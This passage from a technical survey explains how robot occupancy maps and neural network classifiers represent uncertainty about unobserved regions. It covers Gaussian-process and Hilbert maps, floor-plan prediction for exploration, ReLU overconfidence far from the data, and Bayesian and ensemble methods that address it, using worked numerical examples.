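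The robot's position is also uncertain, but most of these maps don't account for that. *Warped Gaussian Processes Occupancy Mapping with Uncertain Inputs* (Ghaffari Jadidi, Valls Miro and Dissanayake, 2017) averages either the kernel or the finished local map over the robot's possible positions. The resulting maps are more uncertain, which correctly reflects the uncertainty in position.

A planner can use the inferred probabilities without treating them as facts. *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (Parimi, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of robots in places such as warehouses, where a spill or a fallen pallet may block several neighbouring locations. Its model links each location directly only to its neighbours, which limits the computation needed. When one robot finds a blocked location, the model lowers the whole team's estimate of the chance that nearby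 locations are passable. The planner then counts a step with probability b of being passable as b + (1 − b)D steps, where D is the length of the detour around it. If b is 0.7, the step counts as 1.3 steps with a two-step detour and 6.7 with a 20-step one. The method reduced total travel time compared with existing methods in 96.3% of the test cases. The planner's prior need not match the real pattern of blockages, but the method relies on some clustering.

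### Hilbert maps

Fabio Ramos and Lionel Ott introduced Hilbert maps in 2015 as a cheaper alternative to Gaussian processes. A Hilbert map describes each location x by a list of features φ(x) whose products approximate a kernel, and applies logistic regression:

p(occupied at x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀφ(x)))

Training adjusts the weights w a little after each labelled point, so the computation needed for one pass grows only in proportion to the number of points. Zou and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of Gaussian-process maps, while Ghaffari Jadidi and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues describe it as lower. Yuan and colleagues add that the original method needs several passes through all the data.

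The main drawback for unobserved space is that training produces a single value for each weight and no variance. Suppose the map represents the same beam as before with three bump-shaped features, centred on the free point, the wall and a point 1 m behind the wall, each with a length scale of 1 m. If the usual training penalty on large weights is set so that the wall has an occupancy probability of 0.90, the point behind it has a higher probability, 0.99, even though no beam has reached it.

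A Bayesian Hilbert map stores a Gaussian distribution over the weights, usually an approximate one. In this example, the penalty corresponds to a prior variance of about 80 for each weight. A standard approximation then gives wᵀφ(x) a variance of about 9 at the wall and about 31 behind it. Averaging over the weights reduces the probability of occupancy to 0.74 at the wall and 0.78 behind it. The space behind the wall still looks occupied because the features link it to the wall, but the larger variance shows that the estimate rests on weaker evidence.

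A Bayesian Hilbert map has finitely many features, so it can lose its variance in the ways already described for such models. Covering the whole mapped area with bump-shaped features makes this less likely, because a bump with no data nearby keeps its prior variance. *RICH-SLAM* (2026), which builds Hilbert maps from radar data while the robot moves, starts from a zero-mean Gaussian process over the log-odds of occupancy. The paper calls this prior uninformative, but the zero mean still implies an occupancy probability of 0.5 for every unseen place.

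### Counting nearby observations

Bayesian kernel inference extends the counting of hits and misses to neighbouring locations. Each location has a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. A hit at distance d adds k(d) to α, and a free point at distance d adds k(d) to β, where the kernel k is 1 at distance zero and decreases with distance. A common choice falls to exactly zero at a chosen reach R. For d below R it is

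k(d) = (2 + cos(2πd/R))/3 · (1 − d/R) + sin(2πd/R)/(2π)

With a reach of 1 m, a hit counts as 0.66 of a hit 25 cm away, 0.17 at 50 cm and nothing at 1 m or beyond. The next table shows how ten hits on the same spot of a wall affect locations directly behind it. The calculation starts from α = β = 1 and leaves out the free points, which have little or no influence there.

| Distance behind the wall | Mean | Standard deviation |
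|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 50 cm | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 75 cm | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 1 m or more | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Every location beyond the kernel's reach stays exactly at the prior, however many scans the robot takes. A squared-exponential kernel has unlimited reach, and a smooth Gaussian process can also overshoot, as it did behind the wall. Zou and colleagues cite BGKOctoMap, an octree map that uses this method to make its estimates more stable.

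Within the reach, the method can still become overconfident because it adds up the observations. Unlike a Gaussian process, it counts two readings of the same spot in full, even though their information overlaps. After 100 hits on the wall, the location 50 cm behind it has a mean occupancy of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The reach also limits which gaps the map can fill, so with a reach of 1 m, the middle of a 3 m gap in the observations stays unknown even if the wall obviously continues.

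Zou and colleagues write that Gaussian-process maps estimate unexplored space with well-calibrated uncertainty, but also that researchers have not studied this uncertainty enough. The second statement fits the published tests better, because a ranking score on observed locations cannot show whether 80% of the unseen places given a 0.8 probability of occupancy are occupied.

### Predicting unseen rooms

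Kernels extend a map by only a metre or two. A robot choosing between two doorways would benefit from knowing what lies many metres beyond them, and buildings are regular enough for it to guess. Corridors continue, rooms along a corridor often have similar widths, and most walls meet at right angles.

*MAPLE* (Aladum and Ahmed, 2026) uses these regularities without training a network. It adapts the Mondrian process, which repeatedly divides a rectangle with random cuts parallel to its sides. Each cut is more likely to split the longer side, so in a 30 by 10 m area there is a 75% chance that the cut splits the 30 m side. MAPLE first extends the observed walls and corridors by random distances. It then places cuts along the extended walls, or at spacings that match the rooms seen so far, and adds doorways so that all the free space connects. This produces one complete floor plan that agrees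 with every observation.

The program draws 16 such plans each time it chooses a destination. For every frontier, it counts the unknown cells the robot would see from there in each plan, averages the counts and divides by the travel distance. The robot goes to the frontier with the highest score, travelling only through space it has observed to be free. A wrong prediction can therefore waste time without leading the robot into an unseen wall.

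MapEx, a learned alternative, uses an ensemble of networks designed to complete images with missing parts, each of which predicts the unknown part of the map. MapEx averages the predictions and uses the average to estimate which cells the robot would see from a frontier. The frontier's score is the variance between the predictions, summed over those cells, so it is higher when the predictions differ more. If all the networks predict the same large empty room behind a door, the score is close to zero, even though the robot would observe hundreds of new cells.

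Aladum and Ahmed compared the methods in simulation on ten floor plans from KTH, a university in Stockholm, and ten maps that robots had made of real buildings. They measured how far the robot travelled before it had seen 90% of the map. With MAPLE, the robot travelled 4 to 23% less than when it always went to the nearest frontier. How MAPLE compared with MapEx depended on the sensor's range.

| Sensor range | MAPLE's travel compared with MapEx, KTH plans | MAPLE's travel compared with MapEx, real buildings |
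|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 46% less | 13% less |
| 10 m | 18% less | 2% more |
| 20 m | within 1% | 5% more |

MAPLE outperformed MapEx on the KTH plans even though MapEx's predictions had the better AUC, Brier score and logarithmic score at every range. With three predictions per method and a 5 m sensor range, switching from MapEx's scoring rule to MAPLE's cut travel by about 48% with MapEx's predictions and 50% with MAPLE's. Aladum and Ahmed also tested a version of MAPLE that ignored the observed walls. Its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, but it explored about as efficiently as the full version and needed less travel on the KTH plans at 5 m. Much of the benefit seems to come from considering several possible layouts separately, even if none of them is accurate.

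The predicted maps are overconfident about unseen cells. The average logarithmic penalty was between 0.84 and 2.22 for MAPLE and MapEx, whereas a map that gave every unseen cell a probability of 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. MAPLE and MapEx had better Brier scores than that map, so a minority of very confident errors probably caused the high penalties. MAPLE estimates the probability that a cell is occupied as the share of the 16 plans in which it is occupied. A cell that is occupied in 5% of all the plans the method could draw has a 44% chance of being free in all 16, and then receives a probability of zero. Adding one imaginary plan with the cell occupied and one with it free would raise that estimate to 1/18, or about 0.06.

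### When a building breaks the pattern

MAPLE assumes that walls meet at right angles, which is far from true in two of the real buildings, the Intel office and FR101. In the Intel office, MAPLE still needed 12 to 32% less travel than going to the nearest frontier. In FR101, it needed 8% more with a 5 m sensor and 5% more with a 10 m sensor, but 26% less with a 20 m sensor. The assumption can therefore make exploration worse, though two buildings are too few to show how often.

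MapEx depends on its training data in a similar way. Its networks were trained on other floor plans from the KTH collection, and in the real buildings the overlap between predicted and actual occupied cells (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.16–0.19 to 0.12–0.13. MAPLE's overlap rose from about 0.15 to 0.18–0.19, so the real buildings were not simply harder to predict. MapEx still had the better AUC in the real buildings, so its ranking of the cells worsened less than its predicted walls.

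MapEx also requires more computation. On one processor core, MapEx took a median of 76.5 seconds to choose a destination on the KTH plans, while MAPLE took 4.0 seconds. A graphics card reduced MapEx's time to 2.65 seconds. All these tests assumed perfect sensors and exact knowledge of the robot's position. Errors in either would also affect the observed walls on which the predictions are based.

### Unknown space in radiance fields and splat maps

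Some newer maps are designed to reproduce what a scene looks like. One example is a neural radiance field, a network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. Training adjusts the network until the images it produces match the camera's photographs. A place that no camera has seen does not affect the match, so the network's output there depends on its design and random starting values. A density near zero may therefore mean either empty space or a lack of data.

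Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a list of coloured, partly transparent blobs on the visible surfaces. The list has no entry for the air in front of a wall or the space behind it, so a planner that treats every place without a blob as free would plan a route through unseen space.

A map with blobs for both occupied and free space can still give a confident estimate where no beam has passed. *GMMap* (2023) gives occupied Gaussian blobs the value 1 and free ones the value 0, and estimates occupancy from an average weighted by the blobs' densities. Suppose an occupied blob is centred at 0 m and a free one at −2 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. At 3 m, both densities are almost zero, but the occupied blob's is about 8 × 10¹³ times the free one's, so the average of the two is almost exactly 1. *GMMap* therefore includes the environment's initial unknown state in the calculation,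 which keeps unexplored regions near 0.5.

*GOFusion* (Bu, Boche and colleagues, 2026) combines a splat map with an occupancy map for a camera-equipped drone. The occupancy map records which space is free, occupied or unknown, and the drone uses it to plan paths. The software adds a new blob to the splat map only in a cell that the drone has just observed to be occupied. Both maps consist of the same local sections, so when the drone corrects its estimate of a section's position, the blobs and occupancy cells in that section move together.

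The splat map has its own measure of uncertainty. For each blob, the software estimates how strongly the images seen so far determine its position and transparency, by calculating how much the images would change if these values changed. The drone then favours viewpoints that would improve the least certain blobs. This measure cannot reveal an unseen room, which has no blobs, so Bu and colleagues add it to the score that the drone already calculates from unknown space in the occupancy map. The occupancy map alone would miss a wall that the drone has located precisely but seen too poorly to draw.

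The separation also lets the drone fly while the splat map still produces poor images. In 16 outdoor flights, images from the live map had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 16.4 decibels, which rose to 24.9 after further processing. Bu and colleagues consider the live quality sufficient because path planning does not depend on it. Their benchmarks cover image quality, position error, speed and memory use, but not how often the map labels unseen space correctly.

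## Why neural networks grow confident far from the data, and what uncertain weights repair

A classifier's output far from its training data depends on the network's design, as a radiance field's output does in a place that no camera has seen. Networks of one widely used design provably become almost certain of one class when the input is far enough from the data.

### Straight lines without end

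A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, every layer only multiplies and adds, and so does the network as a whole. Its class scores are then

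f(x) = Vx + a

where each row of V contains the slopes of one class's score. A different pattern of active units gives a different V and a. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine: flat boundaries divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) has a slope of 0 below x = 0, a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and a slope of 2 everywhere above 1.

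In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) scale up an input so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each. Because the regions are convex, the ray can never re-enter one it has left, so it must eventually reach a region where it stays. From there, every class score changes at a constant rate. The score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

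The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no region's V has two identical rows. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the difference between their scores would stay fixed and neither probability would tend to 1. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway, and they know of no way to enforce identical rows during training.

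Suppose a two-class classifier has log-odds of 2x. Its confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.999999998 at x = 10. Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence to larger x. Dividing the scores by 4 reduces the confidence to 0.62 at x = 1, but it is still 0.993 at x = 10 and approaches 1 as x grows. Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't help either, because the most distant inputs have the highest confidence.

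A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes uncertain far from the data. Its class scores are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from a training input. As in the relevance vector machine, the bumps fade to zero far from the data, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to happen. With ten classes, γ = 1 and bump weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training input is more than 2.2 away.

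The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a ray soon leaves it. To measure how much scaling real networks need, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when these values were moved back into range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. Training on noise raised the required factor for most networks but did not remove the underlying problem.

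### When predictions drift towards a constant

Networks are usually less confident about unfamiliar photographs than about familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 network in the same experiments averaged 0.95 confidence on ordinary test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, where the theorem might suggest a rise, but 0.80 and 0.74 are still far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes.

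*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* reports the drift towards the best constant prediction and tests it on eight data sets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, the researchers trained a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. One network predicted both a value and its variance, and the variance it predicted rose on unfamiliar inputs, which smaller outputs alone cannot explain.

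The paper traces the drift to the size of the network's internal features. Training inputs produce features that lie mostly in the few directions the next layer's weights respond to strongly. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the last layers, the biases dominate. In the networks tested, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

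An engineer can use this by choosing a task whose best constant prediction is cautious. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible decision: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions drift towards these values moves towards abstaining.

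This is consistent with the theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. In a network without biases, multiplying an image by 100 multiplies every score by exactly 100. An unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the normal range but produces features in unusual directions. The drift is only a tendency, and the paper does not fully explain when it occurs. One exception given in the paper is adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the network. Hein and colleagues found the same weakness. When they searched near noise images for the most confident prediction, the average confidence rose to 1.00 in all four of their ordinary networks.

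### Making the last layer uncertain

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, even when many other values would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Computing this distribution, called the posterior, exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate it.

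The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the usual way and places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the posterior probability falls quickly as the weights move away from their trained values, and wide in directions where it hardly changes. A last-layer Laplace approximation does this only for the weights that turn the network's final features φ(x) into scores, and keeps the earlier layers fixed.

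With two classes, the log-odds then have mean μᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), where μ contains the trained weights and Σ is their covariance matrix. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation to the averaged prediction:

p(y = 1 | x) ≈ S(μᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)))

Here S is the logistic function. The denominator moves every probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the predicted class stays the same.

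Suppose the only feature is x itself, and its weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, like the slope in the earlier example of a straight-line latent function. The log-odds again have a mean of 2x and a variance of x². With the logistic approximation, the confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.96 at x = 10. It stays near 0.96 as x grows further, because the approximation's numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to x. The exact limit is again 0.98, the probability that the weight is positive. Far from the data, almost every possible weight gives near certainty in one class or the other, so the average probability of a class is roughly the share of weights that favour it.

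For any number of features, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence far along a ray is at most

S(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ))

where λ is the smallest variance of any combination of the last-layer weights (for a combination of length 1). In the example, this limit is exactly the 0.96 above. The guarantee becomes weaker as training data accumulate, because more data reduce the variance of the weights. If the variance in the example fell to 0.01, the limit would differ from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁴, although the extra data might all come from inside the training support.

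A larger prior variance for the weights lowers confidence far from the training data, but also near it. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that validation data cannot determine which variance to use, since those data lie close to the training data. They therefore chose the variance that gave good predictions on validation images and high uncertainty on noise images, so their results on noise partly reflect that choice.

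In tests with two classes, ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 100. The last-layer approximation lowered this to between 51 and 68%. It also lowered the average confidence on familiar digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. That was probably too low, because the predicted classes did not change and networks rarely misread digits.

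The theorem covers only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more, on noise multiplied by 2,000.

| Training images | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace on all layers | Uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 10% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 10% |
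| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 1% |

The last-layer method worked well on three data sets and failed almost completely on the digits. Networks with a Gaussian process as their output layer had confidences between 43% and 59% on the same kind of noise.

The benefit was small on real photographs. When the CIFAR-10 network received house numbers, its average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%. Its AUC for separating house numbers from familiar images rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, because confidence on the familiar images fell as well. The main attraction of the last-layer method is how little computation it adds. It needs no retraining, and it took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the approximation over all layers.

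### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

The confidence in the example levels off at 0.96 because the standard deviation of the log-odds grows only as fast as their mean. For the confidence to fall to 0.5, the standard deviation has to grow faster than the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many ReLU features.

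A feature max(0, x − c) is zero up to a kink at c and rises in a straight line after it. Suppose the kinks are evenly spaced from zero to infinity, and each feature's weight has an independent Gaussian prior with a variance equal to the spacing. As the spacing shrinks to zero, the total variance at x becomes

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

As an input moves outwards, it keeps passing new kinks, and each one adds another uncertain slope. With a finite number of features, the input eventually passes the last kink, and from there the variance grows only with the square of the distance. The sum of infinitely many features is a Gaussian process with a known kernel, the cubic spline kernel, so the computer doesn't have to store the features. A mirror-image set of features covers negative inputs. When there are several input variables, the method averages the variances computed for each one.

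The added variance is zero at the origin, so the new features hardly affect the fit if engineers centre and scale the data to lie close to it. Engineers can therefore add this variance to a trained Bayesian network without retraining it or changing its mean prediction. The next table shows the confidence in the running example.

| x | Fixed weight | Weight with variance 1 | With x³/3 added to the variance |
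|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 1000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the probabilities approach the uniform distribution for any number of classes. The convergence is slow, though. In the example, confidence first rises to about 0.89 near x = 2.5 and does not fall to 0.51 until x is about 19,000. The speed depends on the constant that multiplies x³/3, and the engineer has to choose that constant.

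The added variance is so small near the data that the basic method has little effect on unfamiliar inputs unless they are extremely distant. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the kernel to the features in the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may be much further from the training data than it is in pixel space. They tested this version on five sets of unfamiliar images for each network. The table gives the false positive rate (lower is better) for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, at a true positive rate of 95%.

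| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With added variance, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With added variance, tuned on noise as well | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The improvement was large for digits and modest elsewhere, and the error rate for CIFAR-100 remained above 60%. Tuning on noise also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the noise with real photographs, which lie closer to the training data, they detected more unfamiliar images, but calibration worsened more. One constant per layer cannot produce high variance on an unfamiliar image and low variance on a similar familiar one.

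### Gaps between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can also lie between two groups of training inputs. A factory might have data from a machine at low and high speeds but none at medium speeds. Making the variance grow with distance from the origin does not help there, since the gap may contain the origin.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, designed a test for this situation. They took standard data sets for predicting a number, sorted the examples by one input variable, trained on the outer thirds and tested on the middle third. They repeated this for each input variable and called the results gap splits. Test examples are usually a random sample of the whole data set, which makes them a poor test of how a model behaves in gaps.

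Foong and colleagues compared several approximations on small networks with 50 units per hidden layer. One was mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent Gaussian variables and adjusts their means and variances to match the posterior as closely as possible. It was among the best methods on the ordinary splits. On the gap splits of two data sets, *energy* and *naval*, it did about as badly as a network with fixed weights, whose average log score was dozens or hundreds of units worse than the best method's. A difference of 10 units would mean a probability density about 22,000 times lower at the correct value.

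A linearised Laplace approximation was the only method that did well on the ordinary splits and avoided severe failures on the gap splits. It accounts for uncertainty in all the weights, including their correlations, but makes predictions using an approximation of the network that is linear in the weights. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, so the full version suits only small networks. Foong and colleagues also had to replace ReLU with a smooth function for this method, because ReLU caused problems with the linearisation. On three other data sets the network with fixed weights was competitive, so the data in a gap are not always hard to predict.

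Mean-field inference fails in gaps because it ignores correlations between weights. Consider the function

w₁ max(0, x + 1) + w₂ max(0, x) + w₃ max(0, x − 1)

with data at x = −1 and at x = 1 and above. Suppose that w₁ = t, w₂ = −2t and w₃ = t, where t is random with a variance of 1. The function is then a tent of height t over the gap and zero everywhere else. Its variance is 1 in the middle of the gap and 0 at the data, as it should be. If the three weights keep their individual variances of 1, 4 and 1 but become independent, the variance in the middle is still 1, but at x = 1 it is 8. A mean-field approximation can fit the data there only by making the variances of the first two weights very small, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

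In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a mean-field distribution over the weights. The theorem covers any line segment that passes through the origin, or that crosses at right angles a plane where one input variable is zero. At any point on the segment that is closer to the origin or plane than both ends are, the variance of the network's output is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each end, it cannot exceed 0.02 at such a point, however far apart the ends are.

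A similar theorem covers Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units each time it makes a prediction and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty. As long as the method never switches off the inputs, its variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at those points. This is because each hidden unit adds to the variance in proportion to max(0, u)², where u is the unit's weighted sum of the inputs. This function is convex, and a sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance cannot rise above both endpoint values.

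Another defect of dropout as a measure of ignorance is that, with a fixed dropout rate, its uncertainty is the same after one observation as after a thousand identical ones. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that copying every training example any number of times leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged.

Foong and colleagues also show that the exact posterior is not overconfident in the gaps between data. They trained networks on two clusters of points and compared mean-field inference and dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks. Both reference methods gave much larger variance between the clusters than at them. The two approximations were as confident in the gap as at the data.

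They then used the *naval* data set, which has 14 input variables, to test whether this matters in practice. They gave each model five labelled examples to start, then added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the example about which the model was most uncertain. The table shows the prediction error afterwards for networks with one and four hidden layers. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

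| Model | One layer, chosen by uncertainty | One layer, chosen at random | Four layers, chosen by uncertainty | Four layers, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, mean-field inference did far worse than choosing examples at random. It never selected an example from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, which lie between the others, and it selected too many from the outer ones.

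### Whether deeper networks solve the problem

The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both mean-field distributions and dropout can match any continuous mean and variance, if the layers are wide enough. One unit in the second layer can control the mean, while another, with a random output weight, controls the variance.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that mean-field inference is much less restrictive in deep networks than its reputation suggests, because multiplying independent weights from successive layers can produce correlated results. If two signals pass through separate weights a₁ and a₂ and then through a shared weight c, the products ca₁ and ca₂ vary together even though the three weights are independent. They prove that three layers of weights are enough to correlate every pair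 of entries in the combined matrix of a linear network.

They also sampled the posterior of networks with about 1,000 weights, and found that ignoring correlations between weights lost much less information in deeper networks. On a small flower-classification data set, a method with full correlations beat mean-field inference in networks with one hidden layer, but not in deeper ones.

The evidence from large networks is less clear. Farquhar and colleagues compare versions of the SWAG method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one network, ignoring correlations between weights raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.0% but also raised the expected calibration error from 0.028 to 0.057. In another, accuracy stayed at 78.6% and the calibration error rose from 0.020 to 0.046. They describe the calibration results as marginally worse. In a comparison of two other methods, the one that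 ignored correlations had the lower calibration error, 0.029 against 0.080.

None of these comparisons tests a gap in the data. Foong and colleagues tested one and found that networks with more hidden layers were still often about ten times too confident between the clusters, measured by the standard deviation. Even when they started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. A suitable mean-field distribution exists, but the usual training objective may favour a different one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that training will find the suitable one. Their argument is persuasive for average performance on familiar inputs, but the gap experiments are better evidence about inputs outside the training support.

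### Ensembles and random prior functions

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their predictions. They don't have to choose a distribution over weights. They use the differences between the copies' predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty, but the method doesn't guarantee that the predictions will differ away from the training data.

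Every ReLU network in an ensemble becomes certain of some class along almost every ray, so the ensemble's confidence far from the data depends only on how many members favor each class. Suppose five members have log-odds of 1.6x, 1.8x, 2x, 2.2x and 2.4x. At x = 10 all five are almost certain of the same class, and so is their average. If the slopes were drawn at random from the distribution in the earlier example, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, all five would be positive in 89% of ensembles.

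Kristiadi and colleagues included deep ensembles in their tests on unfamiliar images. An ensemble had a lower false positive rate than a single ordinary network for digits (23.0% versus 28.2%) and house numbers (11.3% versus 17.8%), but a higher rate for CIFAR-10 (51.0% versus 38.9%).

Members of an ensemble can also agree because the data contain no variation. Osband and colleagues consider a program that learns by trial and error and has not yet received any reward. Each member of its ensemble may learn to predict a reward of zero everywhere, including in situations the program has never encountered. Their agreement then gives the program no reason to explore. Training each member on a different random sample of the data doesn't help, because every sample contains only rewards of zero.

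Their remedy gives each member a random prior function, a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one, and training adjusts only the trainable one until the sum fits the data. All members then agree at the observed inputs. Elsewhere, the differences between the fixed networks usually remain in the predictions.

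In a linear model, this procedure gives the exact posterior if the data also receive random noise. Suppose y = θx plus noise with variance 1, θ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation is y = 2 at x = 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for θ has mean 1 and variance 0.5. To create one ensemble member, the computer draws a random slope s from the prior and adds random noise to the observation, giving y′. Fitting a correction with the usual penalty on large weights gives (y′ − s)/2, so the member's total slope is (y′ + s)/2. Across many members, this slope has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Without the random slope, the variance would be 0.25.

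Wilson and colleagues' fix for random Fourier features also draws a function from the prior and corrects it at the data. Their correction shrinks with distance from the observations, but a trainable network's correction is not guaranteed to. If the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed network at the observed inputs and also cancels it elsewhere, the ensemble members will agree elsewhere too. Osband and colleagues say only that the fixed networks can make this unlikely.

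*The Neural Testbed* (2021) found random prior functions crucial for improving on ordinary deep ensembles in joint predictions, which give probabilities for the labels of several inputs together. The experiment favoured the method because it drew the prior functions from the same process that generated the data. In practice, an engineer has to choose their size and shape without knowing that process. If these fixed networks are too small, the members' predictions hardly differ. If they are ReLU networks like the trained ones, each member remains piecewise affine, so the members can disagree far from the data but each one still makes confident predictions there.

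## Networks that measure distance from their training data

The members of an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree far from the data. Another approach uses a single network and makes its uncertainty depend directly on how far an input lies from the training inputs. Liu and colleagues call this property distance awareness, and they justify it by building on the worst-case argument. To weigh its learned prediction against the uniform distribution, a model must estimate whether an input lies inside the training support, which requires some measure of distance.

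In their definition, a model is distance-aware if some summary of its predictive distribution, such as the variance, has the form

u(x) = v(d(x))

where d(x) is the average distance from x to the training inputs and v is a function that rises with distance. The distance has to suit the data. For sentences, it should reflect differences in meaning and not the number of changed letters.

Distance from the nearest training inputs fits the idea of distance awareness better than the average distance does. Suppose half of the training inputs are at −5 and half at 5. The average distance to them is 5 at either cluster, and also 5 at the empty midpoint. The first version of the method, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), used squared distances. These average 50 at the clusters and 25 at the midpoint,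 so the midpoint counts as closer to the data. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 is nearly certain at the clusters and very uncertain at the midpoint, so it fails both versions of the definition, although both papers give it as the classic example of a distance-aware model.

### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process applied directly to pixels would become uncertain far from its training images, but it would classify photographs poorly, because the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of whether they show similar things. Deep kernel learning therefore uses a network to convert each image x into a list of features h(x) and applies the Gaussian process to those features.

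A Gaussian process applied to a neural network's features measures only distances between those features. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, the Gaussian process gives both the same prediction and the same variance. This failure is called feature collapse. For example, if two classes differ only in the first of two input variables, a network can classify perfectly using the single feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The input (0, 100) then has the same feature value as a training input at (0, 0), so the Gaussian process assigns both the same variance.

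The standard illustration is the two-moons data set, in which the points of two classes form interlocking crescents on a plane. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2021) compares three models on it. An ordinary network assigned low uncertainty everywhere except near the boundary between the classes. A Gaussian process on the features of an unrestricted network still assigned low uncertainty far from both crescents. The paper's own model, DUE, which restricts how the network can distort distances, assigned low uncertainty on the crescents and high uncertainty between and around them.

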